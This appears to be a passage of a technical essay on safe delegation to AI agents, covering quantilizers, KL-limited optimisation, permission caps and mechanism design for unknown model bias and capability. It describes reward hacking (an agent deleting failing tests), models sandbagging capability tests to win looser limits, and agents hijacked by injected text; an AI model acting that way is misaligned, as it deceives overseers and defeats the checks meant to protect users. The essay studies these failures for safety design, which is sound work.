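To illustrate the formula, suppose every outcome is either safe, with a u of 1, or unsafe, with a u of 0, and 1% are safe. There are a million possible situations, each with its own set of attainable outcomes. The agent will know which situation it is in, but the designer must write v before finding out. For W to reach 0.5, v must rank a safe outcome highest among the attainable ones in half of the situations. A random v would do so in 1% of them. Raising the rate from 1% to 50% takes at least 2.33 bits per situation, and what the designer specifies for one situation doesn't help with any other.

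### Whether the requirement is prohibitive

Marklund and colleagues call the required amount of information prohibitive. That depends heavily on the inputs, especially p.

| Threshold, t | r | Attainability, p | Bits needed | Size as a file |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.01 | 1 in 1 million | 2.3 million | 0.29 MB |
| 0.1 | 0.01 | 1 in 1 million | 0.21 million | 0.03 MB |
| 0.5 | 0.0001 | 1 in 1 million | 5.6 million | 0.71 MB |
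| 0.5 | 0.01 | 1 in 1 billion | 2.3 billion | 290 MB |
| 0.5 | 0.01 | 1 in 2 | 4.7 | Less than a byte |

A file of 0.29 MB is smaller than most photographs, but information about preferences is harder to collect than to store. If people provide it by choosing between pairs of outcomes, each choice gives at most one bit, so the designer needs at least 2.3 million choices. At 30 seconds each, that is about ten years of full-time work for one person, which a large company could afford. With an attainability of one in a billion, it would take one person nearly 10,000 years. Both times are minimums, and a v with enough bits could still be unsafe.

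The bound counts only the bits needed to pick out some safe outcome, however long its full description would be. If 1% of outcomes are safe, that takes about 6.6 bits. Marklund and colleagues suggest that specifying one outcome of the coding agent's work might take terabytes, and that the designer might need a contingency plan of millions or billions of outcomes. But the bound would reach a terabyte only if just one outcome in 2 to the power of 8 trillion were safe.

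Such fractions are possible if we count every detail. The same researchers give the example of a world in the building game Minecraft with a billion blocks of 440 types. Describing one arrangement takes about 8.8 billion bits, and almost all arrangements are a jumble. But a player who likes one city will also like the same city with one block changed.

Theorem 1 excludes this kind of similarity because it assumes that the values of different outcomes are independent. A second theorem relaxes the assumption by sorting outcomes into groups, so that all outcomes in a group have the same u and only the values of different groups are independent. The formula stays the same, except that p is now the attainability of a group. Marklund and colleagues argue that this would hardly help, because similar outcomes tend to be attainable in the same environments, so a group may be no easier to reach than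 any of its members.

The argument is weaker for broad groups. "The grid runs as it did yesterday" covers very many detailed outcomes, and an agent could nearly always bring about one of them by leaving the software alone. If a group with a single value is attainable even half the time, the bound falls to 4.7 bits, as in the last row of the table. The designer's task may still be difficult, but the theorem is no longer a reason to think so. The bound is most worrying for ambitious tasks, where leaving things alone doesn't count as success and nobody knows in advance which good outcomes will be possible.

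The definition of catastrophe is also unsettled. In *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (November 2026), Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy call their earlier use of an agent with an unrelated goal problematic, because it relies on facts about what such an agent would achieve. They now compare W with two other quantities. The baseline value is what the principal gets if nobody deploys an agent. The orthogonal value is what the principal would get if the state of the world had nothing to do with human preferences, as in a Minecraft world filled with random blocks. In a small grid example, the baseline is 7.8 and the orthogonal value is 0, so an agent that leaves the principal with 3.9 has undone half of the benefit.

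### Holding the agent near a starting point

If v can't contain enough information for full optimisation, the principal can ask for less optimisation. Marklund and colleagues start from P₀, which picks at random among the best uninformed policies. The agent then chooses a new distribution over policies, P, to maximise

λ × E[v] − KL(P ‖ P₀)

where KL(P ‖ P₀) = Σ P(π) ln(P(π)/P₀(π)) measures how far P has moved from P₀. The number λ is the optimisation pressure. At λ = 0 the agent stays at P₀, and as λ grows it approaches full optimisation. The solution multiplies the starting probability of each policy by e to the power of λ times its expected v, then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1.

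Their "Goldilocks' law" states that however few bits the designer can convey, some v within that limit and some λ above 0 make W exceed the contemporary value. It requires only that the best uninformed policies sometimes differ in how well they turn out. If v has too few bits to satisfy Theorem 1, full optimisation would leave W below the safety threshold. In that case, the restrained agent does better than both an idle agent and an unrestrained one.

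An example from *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) can show the pattern. A model gives one of three answers. The first has a u of 0.9 and a v of 0.62, and the second has a u of 0.6 and a v of 0.48. The model starts by giving each of these 49% of the time. The third answer is a hack with a u of only 0.4 but the highest v, 0.64, and the model starts by giving it 2% of the time. Applying the formula to these numbers gives:

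| Optimisation pressure, λ | Chance of the hack | W |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | 0.74 |
| 10 | 4% | 0.82 |
| 30 | 7% | 0.86 |
| 100 | 23% | 0.78 |
| 300 | 94% | 0.43 |
| No limit | 100% | 0.40 |

At first, most of the pressure moves the model from the second answer to the first, which helps. Later it moves the model from the first answer to the hack.

The Goldilocks theorem proves that a good setting exists but gives no method for finding it. The proof constructs v by shrinking u and adding random noise unrelated to u, then shows that W starts to rise as λ increases from 0. The rise may be tiny, and the proof doesn't identify the λ at which it ends. The proof also doesn't cover a v that someone has already written, whose mistakes may be related to u.

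For some proxies, any λ above 0 gives a lower W than copying humans does. Suppose that human engineers faced with the failing tests from the earlier example report the cause 30% of the time, patch the code 69% of the time and delete the tests 1% of the time. With the values used earlier (a u of 1, 3 and −20, and a v of 1, 2 and 4), an agent that copied the engineers would have a W of 2.17. W falls to 2.12 at λ = 0.2 and 0.80 at λ = 1, because deletion has the highest v and so its probability grows faster than that of a patch.

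Companies commonly use a penalty of this kind when they train language models on human feedback, penalizing departures from the original model. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) studied when this works. If the errors in v are independent of u and very large errors are extremely rare, as with a normal distribution, relaxing the penalty can raise u without limit, provided u is unbounded. If very large errors are more common, some policies stay close to the original model and have an enormous average v, but are no better for the principal than that model.

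For example, suppose the original model takes some action once in a million times, and the action has a v of 1 million by mistake. A policy that takes it once in a thousand times raises the average v by about 1,000. Its KL distance from the original model is only about 0.006, because it behaves like the original model the other 999 times.

Kwa and colleagues tested two reward models, which are networks trained to predict human ratings. They found mostly reassuring distributions of scores but warn that future reward models may differ. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) proves that using another measure of distance, the Rényi divergence, prevents this unlimited growth in v for a broad class of heavy-tailed errors.

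### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor proposed a simpler limit in a paper on quantilizers, which MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarises. (MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, employed Taylor at the time.) The principal supplies a base distribution of actions that seems reasonably safe, such as the actions a human might take, weighted by how likely a human is to take them. The quantilizer ranks these actions by expected v, keeps the top fraction q of the distribution, and picks from that part at random. (This q has nothing to do with the chance of a hijack, for which the letter stood earlier.)

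In the example of the failing tests, a quantilizer with q = 0.5 keeps the 1% of cases in which engineers delete the tests and fills the rest of the top half with patches. It therefore deletes the tests 2% of the time and writes a patch 98% of the time, which gives a W of 2.54. This is better than copying the engineers, whereas the KL formula could only do worse than copying them. Here the quantilizer can at most double the probability of any action, however high the action's v.

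In general, a quantilizer multiplies an action's base probability by at most 1/q, as the definition in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) makes explicit. If c(a) is the cost of an action that v fails to count, and it is never negative, then

E[c] under the quantilizer ≤ (1/q) × E[c] under the base distribution

Suppose a randomly chosen base action has a one-in-a-million chance of causing a disaster. With q = 0.01, the chance is at most one in 10,000. If the disaster would cost $10 million, the expected loss per decision is $10 for the random base action and at most $1,000 with q = 0.01. The loss reaches $1,000 only if all the risk lies in the top 1% of actions. If risky actions are no more common there than elsewhere, it stays at $10.

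The principal doesn't need to know which actions are dangerous. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares quantilizing to picking at random from a large heap of apples with one rotten apple in it. Taylor also proved that quantilizing is optimal in a particular sense. According to the online explanation *explained simply quantilizers*, no other method does better if all the principal knows about the hidden cost is a limit on its expected value under the base distribution.

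The same explanation describes an easier method that is almost as good, in which the agent samples N actions from the base distribution and takes the one with the highest v. With N = 100, a disaster with a one-in-a-million chance per sample again has at most a one-in-10,000 chance of being chosen, because it must first appear among the 100 samples.

### Choosing the base distribution

The guarantee gives little protection against mistakes that are common in the base distribution. If engineers delete failing tests 1% of the time and deletion has the highest v, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 deletes the tests every time. The bound still holds, but it allows this because 100 times 1% is 100%. So v must already penalise common mistakes. The online essay *when to use quantilization* suggests that it will, because designers may forget rare failures but should remember the mistakes they often make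 themselves.

The base distribution would often come from a model trained to imitate people, and the model would sometimes be wrong about what people do. Suppose engineers never delete a production database, but the model gives this a probability of 0.1% because it hasn't seen enough examples to rule it out. An agent that copies the model exactly has a KL distance of zero from it and deletes a database once in every 1,000 decisions. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 could delete one once in every ten.

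Cohen and colleagues show that this problem is worst in new situations. When something unprecedented happens, an ideal imitator must be uncertain about what the people it imitates would do, so it gives some probability to many things they would never do. Simple behaviour is especially hard for it to rule out, and Cohen and colleagues argue that policies that get nearly the maximum reward tend to be simple. An agent can therefore wait for a new situation and then follow such a policy while staying fairly close to the imitator. More training data reduces the problem extremely slowly, because simple events that have never happened before keep occurring.

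They tested part of this argument by training an agent whose behaviour had to stay close to that of Mixtral-8x7B, a language model. The model still gave some probability to simple behaviour, and the agent exploited this. They call the results bad but not catastrophic. They propose an imitator that asks for help when uncertain, but they had no practical way to test it.

### Repeated use and lost performance

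Taylor's bound applies to one decision, and MIRI notes that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. If each decision independently has a one-in-10,000 chance of disaster, the chance of at least one disaster is about 10% after 1,000 decisions and 63% after 10,000, a number a coding agent can easily reach in a week. Sampling from the base distribution, with a one-in-a-million chance of disaster per decision, would bring the total chance to only about 1% after 10,000 decisions.

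The problem is worse when a single disaster requires several steps. Suppose it requires three unusual steps in a row, each with a probability of 1% under the base distribution, so the whole sequence has a probability of one in a million. If a quantilizer with q = 0.01 chooses one step at a time, and the bad step has the highest v each time, it takes all three and the disaster is certain. If it chooses once among complete plans sampled from the base distribution, the probability is at most one in 10,000. The principal should therefore apply the limit to whole plans where possible, although a plan made at the start can't respond to everything the agent learns later.

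A stricter limit also excludes good actions that are unusual. If the best solution to a problem has a one-in-a-million chance under the base distribution, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 has at most a 1-in-10,000 chance of choosing it on each attempt. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, says that weaker optimisation of this general kind would significantly reduce performance because it restricts all of an agent's planning, and that the safety benefit is unlikely to justify the loss. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) notes that the KL penalty used in training limits how much a model can learn by keeping it close to its starting point.

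There is some contrary evidence, but only from small problems. According to a description on the software index Ecosyste.ms, one set of experiments found that a quantilizing agent earned a higher true reward than both imitation and ordinary reinforcement learning in every environment tested. The environments were simple games and simulations, where human play is easy to record as a base distribution.

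Choosing q is also difficult. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) left open when an agent could adjust a similar threshold itself. A principal can try several values of q and measure u on a sample of results, but the sample will rarely contain a one-in-10,000 disaster.

### Removing actions instead

Withholding a permission reduces the probability of an action to zero, while limiting optimisation only keeps it low. The failing tests show how the two interact. This table gives W when the engineers' habits are the base distribution:

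| How the agent chooses | Deletion permitted | Deletion removed |
|---|---|---|
| Copies the engineers | 2.17 | 2.39 |
| Quantilizer, q = 0.5 | 2.54 | 3.00 |
| Maximises v | −20.00 | 3.00 |

Once the agent can no longer delete, v and u agree on the best remaining action, so there is no reason to limit how hard the agent pursues v. The principal has conveyed information about u through D instead of v. For the same reason, the bound in Theorem 1 need not apply to an agent with well-chosen permissions. The theorem assumes that whether an outcome is attainable is unrelated to how good it is, but a principal who withholds harmful actions makes the attainable outcomes better than average.

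Removing an action works however often the agent runs and however high the action's v is. It also works against hijacking, provided that software outside the model enforces the removal. A quantilizer's bound would still hold if an attacker changed only v, because it holds for any v. But injected text will usually also reach the model that proposes the actions, and can make that model likely to propose a harmful one.

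However, the principal can forbid an action on its own only if the permission system distinguishes it from other actions. If patches and rewritten tests both count as editing a file, forbidding one forbids the other, and the agent can only report the cause, which gives a W of 1. Keeping the permission and using the quantilizer gives a W of 2.54. Limiting optimisation is most useful against harmful actions that fall under a permission the task needs and are rare in the base distribution.

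## How large the permitted set should be when the agent's bias is known

Deleting failing tests is never what the principal wants, but many permissions cover actions that differ only in degree. An advertising agent with a $1,000 allowance should sometimes spend all of it and sometimes only $50, and it often knows better than its principal which amount is right. If it also overspends predictably, say by $250 every time, the principal can work out where to set the cap.

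Bengt Holmström set out this kind of problem in his 1977 doctoral thesis and a 1984 article. The principal can't pay the agent to use its private information well, so it can only restrict the agent's choices. Melumad and Shibano (1991), in *Communication in Settings with No Transfers*, studied a version in which the principal commits in advance to how it will respond to each report the agent might send. This amounts to choosing a permitted set, because the agent will send whichever report leads to the action it likes best. Alonso and Matouschek (2008), in *Optimal delegation*, described the best permitted set for a much wider range of cases. They also gave conditions under which it is an interval (an unbroken range of actions) and showed that these hold when the two parties' preferences are similar enough.

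The standard model assumes that the agent can't walk away, which fits an AI agent better than an employee. *The Economics of Convex Function Intervals* (Augias and Uhe, 2025) found that a principal grants more discretion when the agent has better outside options.

### The best cap

Let s be the action that would suit the principal best. Only the agent observes s, which is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. In the advertising example, 0 stands for $0 and 1 for $1,000. Each party loses the square of the distance between the action a and the action it would like, and the agent would like s + b:

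u = −(a − s)²

v = −(a − s − b)²

If the principal sets no limit, the agent always chooses s + b and W is −b². If the principal allows no discretion, the best fixed action is ½ and W is −1/12, because the average squared distance between s and ½ is 1/12.

Under a cap c, the agent chooses s + b when that is below c, and c otherwise. The cap therefore binds when s is above c − b. In the other cases the loss is still b², so

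W = −b²(c − b) − ∫ (c − s)² ds, with s running from c − b to 1

W = −b²(c − b) − [b³ + (1 − c)³] / 3

The slope of W with respect to c is (1 − c)² − b². It is positive when c is below 1 − b and negative between 1 − b and 1 + b, where the cap stops binding. The best cap is therefore 1 − b, and putting that into the formula gives

W = −b² + (4/3)b³

This holds for a bias of up to ½. The agent never wants less than b, so with a larger bias it would hit such a cap every time, and the principal might as well fix the action at ½.

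| Bias, b | W with no cap | Best cap | W with the best cap | W with no discretion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | −0.0100 | 0.90 | −0.0087 | −0.0833 |
| 0.25 | −0.0625 | 0.75 | −0.0417 | −0.0833 |
| 0.40 | −0.1600 | 0.60 | −0.0747 | −0.0833 |
| 0.50 | −0.2500 | 0.50 | −0.0833 | −0.0833 |

The advertising agent has a bias of 0.25, so its cap should be $750. When the right amount is $300, it spends $550, and when the right amount is above $500, it spends $750. It hits the cap half the time. A quarter of the time, the principal would want it to spend more than the cap allows.

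When the agent's bias b is between about 0.29 and 0.5, full access is worse for the principal than no access. A principal who considered only those two options would give the agent no discretion, although giving it discretion up to a cap would be better than either.

Holmström proved that an interval is the best permitted set in this uniform case. *Benefiting from Bias* (Ball and Gao, 2023) shows that the rule for the cap extends to other distributions. The cap should equal the principal's preferred action averaged over the cases in which the agent hits the cap. In the uniform case, those preferred actions run from c − b to 1, with an average of (1 + c − b)/2, and setting that equal to c gives 1 − b again. A principal could check an existing cap by sampling the occasions when the agent hit it and working out what the right amount would have been on each. If those amounts average less than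 the cap, the cap is too high. This may take some effort, but it doesn't require an estimate of b.

A rough estimate of b is enough to set a cap that improves on having none. In the uniform case with a bias of up to a third, any cap between 1 − 2b and 1 + b beats no cap. For the advertising agent, that range is $500 to $1,250. A cap of 1, the most the principal could want to spend, requires no estimate of b. It gives a W of −b² + (2/3)b³, and its improvement over no cap is exactly half that of the best cap. *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control* applies the same quadratic model to AI agents whose bias is unknown, with the cap set after testing.

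### Sets with gaps

A cap leaves every lower action available. In the uniform case, also removing actions from the middle does not help the principal. Suppose the principal forbids spending between $400 and $600. An agent that wants to spend $450 will spend $400 instead, and one that wants to spend $550 will spend $600. Average spending stays the same, but each choice fits its circumstances less well. A gap of width 2g adds g²/3 to the average loss in the cases it affects.

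A gap starts to help when the agent would round down much more often than up. If f is the probability density of s, meaning how common each value is, Ball and Gao's condition for an interval to be best under a constant bias is

f′(s) / f(s) > −1/b

With b at 0.25, the density would have to fall by about a third for every $100 before a small gap became worthwhile. The condition for a cap to be best is easier to meet when b is small. *Relational Delegation* (Alonso and Matouschek, 2004) likewise found that a cap is best for small biases, in a model where the principal deals with a long series of agents.

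When jobs come in only a few sizes, leaving gaps in the permitted set can work very well. Suppose 90% of advertising jobs call for $100 and the rest for $1,000, and the agent always wants to spend $200 more than the job calls for. Under a cap of $1,000, it spends $300 on each small job. If the principal permits only $100 and $1,000, the agent spends $100 on a small job, because that is closer to the $300 it wants. On a large job it wants $1,200 and spends $1,000, so the principal gets the ideal amount in both cases. This works whenever the right amounts are more than 2b apart (here $400). In *Optimal Delegation with a Finite Number of States*, Anesi and Seidmann (2009) found that the best sets in such cases have a different structure from Holmström's, and that they approach his as the number of possible states grows.

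Leaving a gap in the permitted set can also correct an agent that reacts too weakly to the state. Melumad and Shibano showed that when the principal and agent disagree enough, the principal's best rule jumps from one action to another. *Generalized Delegation* (Amador, Bagwell and Carpizo, 2025) restates the exact condition for the uniform case. The principal should permit only two actions if the principal's preferred action changes more than twice as fast with the state as the agent's does, and the two agree in some state. Both permitted actions are more extreme than any the agent would choose freely.

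For example, suppose an agent adjusts the number of servers to match demand. Depending on demand, the agent would like to add between 0 and 100 servers, while the principal would like to do anything from removing 100 to adding 200. The best permitted set contains only two actions, removing 25 servers and adding 125. With servers counted in hundreds, W is −0.33 if the agent chooses freely, −0.75 if the principal fixes the number, and −0.19 with the two permitted actions.

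Amador and colleagues also give an example in which the best permitted set excludes the middle and leaves some flexibility at each end. It could describe an agent that releases a software update to a share of users equal to its confidence in the update, with every level of confidence equally likely. The principal would release the update to nobody if the confidence is below 37.5% and to everybody if it is above 62.5%, with the share rising steeply in between. The best permitted set allows a release to at most 7% of users or at least 93%. By the formulas in the example, this raises W from −0.047 to −0.017.

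### Agents that have to find things out

So far the agent has known s from the start. In practice, an agent may have to read logs or run tests to learn s, and it may skip this if its training or budget gives it a reason to save effort. Restricting what the agent is permitted to do can then lead it to learn more about s.

Suppose a service needs either 0 or 10 extra servers, with equal probability. The principal and the agent both lose the square of any error, and the agent loses another 30 if it finds out which number is right. If the agent may add any number, it adds 5 without finding out, because a certain loss of 25 is smaller than 30. If it may add only 0 or 10, it would lose 50 on average by guessing, so it finds out and adds the right number. W rises from −25 to 0, provided that the principal doesn't share the agent's loss of 30. If the agent lost 60 by finding out, it would guess instead,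 and the restriction would lower W from −25 to −50.

Ball and Gao study a biased agent in this position. When the bias is small, the best permitted set has a cap and a gap around the action the agent would take if it learned nothing. Under some assumptions about how burdensome effort is to the agent, the principal even prefers a slightly biased agent to an unbiased one. Forbidding the agent's favourite uninformed action harms the principal less when the agent is slightly biased, because an unbiased agent's favourite would also be the principal's.

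*Optimally Biased Expertise* (Ilinov, Matveenko and colleagues, 2022) describes a case in which restrictions of this kind have no value. The principal and the agent start with the same beliefs, and both get 1 if the action matches the state and 0 otherwise. The agent chooses what to learn and bears the whole cost of learning it. Under these conditions, the unrestricted set is always optimal for the principal (Proposition 8).

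Suppose a bug is in one of three modules, with probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%, and the agent must choose one to repair. Forbidding the agent to choose the first module might make it investigate more carefully, but it would then be wrong whenever the bug was there. In the server example, the principal lost nothing directly by forbidding the agent to add 5, because that was never the right action. A principal who wants to stop an agent from relying on a default should therefore first find out how often the default is correct.

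In the same model, the principal can gain by choosing a different agent. Ilinov and colleagues show that the best agent favors the same state as the principal but is less sure, and so learns more. If the principal thinks one state is four times as likely as another, the best agent thinks it is twice as likely.

### Choosing among separate proposals

Many options can't be placed on a single scale from low to high. In Mark Armstrong and John Vickers's 2010 model, an agent finds several options and proposes one. The principal can judge the proposal but never sees the options the agent passed over. Kleinberg and Kleinberg (2018) used a very similar model in *Delegated Search Approximates Efficient Search* to ask how much the principal loses by delegating the search.

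Suppose the principal accepts any proposal whose value to the principal, u, reaches a threshold t. For a suitable t, the principal's expected utility is at least half of what the principal would get by seeing all the options and picking the best, however far the agent's value, v, is from u. This guarantee requires that the options be independent draws, that none be worth less than 0 to the principal, and that a rejection leave the principal with 0. If u and v are also independent of each other and vary continuously, a different threshold raises the guarantee from 50% to 1 − 1/e, or about 63%.

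For the 50% guarantee, t is the median value of the best option, so there is a probability of ½ that at least one option passes. When one does, the principal gets at least t. Each option that passes also has at least an even chance of being the only one, and the agent must then propose it, which gives the principal the full amount by which it exceeds t. Adding these two parts gives

W ≥ ½t + ½E[total excess over t] ≥ ½E[u of the best option]

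The last step follows because the best option is never worth more than t plus the total excess. (If several options can have exactly the same value, the principal may need to reject a proposal that only equals t.)

For example, suppose the agent finds three options, each with a u equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1. The median of the best one is 0.79. An agent may ignore the principal's interests or actively oppose them:

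| Rule | W if v is unrelated to u | W if the agent wants the lowest u |
|---|---|---|
| Accept any proposal | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Accept a u of 0.79 or more | 0.45 | 0.44 |
| Principal picks the best option | 0.75 | 0.75 |

The threshold nearly doubles W with the hostile agent, but slightly lowers it with the indifferent one because half the time no option passes. A principal who knew that the agent was indifferent would do better with a threshold of 0.46, which gives a W of 0.66. The guaranteed threshold therefore protects a principal who knows what the options are usually worth but has little idea what the agent wants.

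A rule accepting only patches that pass a set of tests works similarly. The principal doesn't need to know which other patches the agent considered, but does need tests that measure u reasonably well and that the agent can't rewrite.

### Several decisions at once

A principal can give an agent more freedom over several decisions by limiting them together. Kleiner (2026), in *Optimal Delegation in a Multidimensional World*, considers two independent decisions of the uniform kind, with the same bias b in each. If b is ½ or more and the principal delegates the decisions separately, it can do no better than fix both actions. Kleiner shows that the principal should instead fix the total of the two actions and let the agent choose the split.

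Suppose the advertising agent runs two campaigns and would like to overspend by $500 or more on each. If the principal fixes total spending at $1,000, the agent can't overspend on both. It can move money from the campaign that needs less to the one that needs more, and since its bias is the same for both, it chooses the split that the principal would choose. The remaining loss arises because the total stays at $1,000 even when the campaigns need more or less. W is −0.083 for the two campaigns together, compared with −0.167 if the principal fixes both amounts, regardless of the size of b.

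The advantage of fixing only the total grows with the number of decisions. With ten campaigns, fixing the total at $5,000 still gives a W of −0.083, because high and low needs tend to cancel out. Fixing each amount separately gives −0.83. In a related result from 2016, Alex Frankel proved that the loss per decision shrinks towards zero as the number of independent decisions grows.

With two campaigns, a fixed total gives a higher W than separate caps only if b is above 0.25, and the two give the same W at exactly 0.25. Kleiner finds that for any bias below ½ the best set has a curved boundary, so how much the agent must give up in one decision to get more in the other varies along the boundary. Such a boundary would be hard to write into a permission system, so a principal might reasonably settle for whichever of the two simpler rules gives the higher W.

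A fixed total works badly if the agent favours one of the decisions. Suppose it wants to overspend by $500 on the first campaign and has no bias on the second. It then moves money from the second campaign to the first, and W falls to −0.208, which is worse than fixing both amounts.

### When the principal has no probabilities

The best cap depends on how often each state occurs, and a principal who starts using an agent for a new kind of work may not know this. *Delegation without Priors* considers a principal who knows only b and that s lies between 0 and 1, and who wants the rule with the smallest worst-case loss. Among fixed permitted sets, full access minimizes the worst-case loss if b is at most ½, and that loss is b². If b is larger, the principal should fix the action at ½, which has a worst-case loss of ¼.

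A cap of 1 − b does equally well by this worst-case standard. Its loss is b² both when s is low, because the agent chooses s + b, and when s is 1, because the cap is too low by b. A principal who thinks the uniform distribution is roughly right can therefore use the cap without increasing the worst-case loss.

The principal does better by choosing the permitted set at random than by using any fixed set. Suppose b is ½. With probability ⅓ the principal fixes the action at 0.25, and with probability ⅔ the agent may choose anything from 0.5 to 1. Mixing the two helps because fixing the action at 0.25 does badly when s is high, while the wider set does badly when s is low. The worst-case expected loss is 0.1875, compared with 0.25 for the best fixed set.

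The best random rule always permits one default action, a₀. It sometimes adds an interval, with a random floor and ceiling, and it never permits the actions immediately above the default:

a₀ = b(1 − ½e^(1 − 1/b))

The lowest floor is 2b − a₀, and the worst-case loss is a₀². When b is 0.5, the default is 0.41 and the agent is never allowed to choose anything between 0.41 and 0.59. An agent that faces a state of 0 would prefer 0.5, which is equally far from both ends of the gap, so it has no reason to leave the default. The worst-case loss is 0.166, a third less than with a fixed set. When b is 0.25, the loss is 0.059, compared with 0.0625 for a fixed set, so randomising hardly seems worth the trouble.

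These results depend on the principal knowing little. *Delegation without Priors* cites related work in which the principal knows the average state, and the best rule is then an interval or a random choice among intervals. A principal with a log of a few hundred past tasks usually knows the average state and much more, and can use the log to set the cap.

### When least privilege is the best rule

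The value of a single permission p comes from the occasions when the agent uses it. If merely holding p doesn't change what the agent or anyone else does on other occasions, then

W(D with p) − W(D) = P(agent uses p) × E[u(p) − u(what it would have done instead) | it uses p]

If the job never calls for p, the agent will use it only by mistake, in pursuit of other goals or when hijacked. These uses lower W on average, so the principal should withhold p. The principal doesn't have to estimate the size of the expected harm, only to know that there is some and that p has no expected benefit. Least privilege is therefore easier to apply than a calculated cap.

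Under least privilege, the agent gets every permission that the job may need and no others. This gives the best permitted set D if each of those permissions does more good than harm, but that condition fails for a biased agent. The advertising job may call for any amount up to $1,000, so the cap under least privilege would be $1,000. The best cap for the principal is $750, even though the job sometimes needs more, because the agent would exceed $750 mainly when it shouldn't.

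Least privilege can also be too strict, if the principal has to set permissions before knowing what the tasks will be. Suppose write access is worth $20 to the user of a coding assistant on a task that needs it, and nothing on other tasks. Whenever the assistant holds write access, there is also a one-in-1,000 chance per task of an attack that costs $2,000, so holding it costs $2 per task on average. The user can grant it permanently, never grant it, or decide afresh for each task. The average gain per task, before counting the user's time, is:

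| Share of tasks that need write access | Always granted | Never granted | Decided for each task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | −$1.00 | $0 | $0.90 |
| 10% | $0 | $0 | $1.80 |
| 20% | $2.00 | $0 | $3.60 |
| 80% | $14.00 | $0 | $14.40 |

If the user must choose once for all tasks, write access is worth granting when more than one task in ten needs it. Most tasks may still not need it, and an auditor looking at any one of those would probably call it excessive. The user accepts an expected loss of $2 per task from attacks so that the assistant can write code when needed. A low rate of use is therefore weak evidence for removing a permission, unless the auditor also knows how much the permission is worth when the agent uses it. With the same risk of attack, a permission that the agent needs once in 100 tasks would have to be worth more than $200 on that one task.

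Deciding for each task is always at least as good, before the cost of deciding. If Δ is the net benefit of granting the permission for a given task, then

E[max(0, Δ)] ≥ max(0, E[Δ])

The left side is the gain from deciding for each task, and the right side is the gain from the better of the two permanent choices. *Delegation without Priors* uses the same inequality to explain why an agent should see the terms of an offer before deciding whether to apply. The two sides differ only if Δ is positive for some tasks and negative for others. In the table, the difference is largest when 10% of tasks need write access, at $1.80 per task. It is $1.60 at 20% and $0.40 at 80%. If the user's time is worth $30 an hour, deciding for each task is worthwhile only if each decision takes less than about three minutes at 20%, or less than 48 seconds at 80%.

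## Setting permissions when capability and alignment are unknown

The principal set the advertising agent's cap at $750 because they knew it would overspend by $250. With a new model, the principal may not know how far it will overspend or how much it can do. Companies test models before deciding on their permissions, but the results can mislead them if a model deliberately underperforms to get a looser limit.

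*Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control*, a September 2026 paper by the economists Dirk Bergemann, Andrew Koh and Stephen Morris, applies mechanism design to this problem. Mechanism design is the study of rules for dealing with people, or here AI agents, who have private information. Only the agent knows its type, which consists of the actions it is able to carry out, its utility v, its beliefs, and the information it will get before it acts. The agent makes a report, the principal's rule turns the report into a permitted set, and the agent then learns more about the situation and acts. A report can be a test score, an interview, a request for approval or a record from a trial period.

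### Hiding ability

An agent can fail a capability test on purpose, but it can't pass one without having the capability. If an agent breaks into a test server, that proves it has the ability, while a failure is much weaker evidence that it doesn't. Researchers call deliberate underperformance sandbagging. Bergemann and colleagues cite experiments in which models did this when told that a high score would lead to restrictions. The pattern could also arise in a model that doesn't understand its situation, because if developers retrain or discard the models they catch misbehaving, the models that remain may be those that misbehave only when oversight is weak.

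Sandbagging matters for permissions only if a lower score can lead to a looser limit. Suppose the advertising job goes to one of two agents, with equal probability. The weaker agent can spend up to $900 and the stronger one up to $1,000. One is always biased toward overspending by $400, and the other has no bias. A principal who could tell them apart would cap the biased agent at $600 and set no cap on the other.

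If the weaker agent is the biased one, the principal can solve the problem by setting a test that only the stronger agent can pass and removing the cap for any agent that passes. The stronger agent benefits from passing. If the stronger agent is the biased one, the principal would like to cap the agent that passes, but then the stronger agent would fail on purpose. The principal's best option is therefore to set one cap of $717 for both.

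| Which agent is biased | W with one cap | W with caps based on tests | W with full knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| The weaker | −0.0436 | −0.0373 | −0.0373 |
| The stronger | −0.0436 | −0.0436 | −0.0375 |

The principal has to know which of these cases applies. If the principal wrongly believes that the weaker agent is the biased one, the stronger, biased agent passes the test, loses its cap and overspends, while the unbiased agent is capped at $600. W is then −0.0693. With one cap for both agents, W is −0.0436 in either case, so a principal who doesn't know how bias and capability are related has a good reason to ignore the test.

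### Caps based on test results

Proposition 3 in the paper covers a continuous range of agents. Let c now stand for capability, the highest action an agent is able to take. The bias b(c) depends only on capability, and the principal knows the function but not the agent's c. A principal who also knew c would set the cap at 1 − b(c), as in the previous section, or at c if that is lower. (A cap above c has no effect.)

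Any agent can pass for a weaker one. An agent will therefore reveal its capability only if the cap never falls as measured capability rises. The proposition describes the best caps that meet this condition:

- If bias falls as capability rises, the ideal caps already meet the condition, and testing achieves what full knowledge would.
- If bias rises with capability, one common cap does as well as any rule based on test results.
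- If bias rises over part of the range and falls over another, the principal gives some neighbouring types the same cap and tailors the rest.

Bergemann and colleagues give an example in which bias rises with capability, using b = 0.4c − 0.1 for capabilities between 0.5 and 1. An agent with a capability of 1 has a bias of 0.3 and an ideal cap of 0.70. An agent with a capability of 0.75 has a bias of 0.2, which would suggest a cap of 0.80, but the agent can't go above 0.75, so its cap is effectively 0.75. The stronger agent could raise its cap from 0.70 to 0.75 by posing as the weaker one. It would do better still by posing as an agent with a capability of 0.79, where the ideal cap is loosest.

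The best common cap satisfies

(1 − cap)² = average of b² among agents able to exceed the cap

If capability is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0.5 and 1, the solution is about 0.75. Among agents able to exceed 0.75, the average of b² is 0.063, and its square root is 0.25. About half of the agents are affected.

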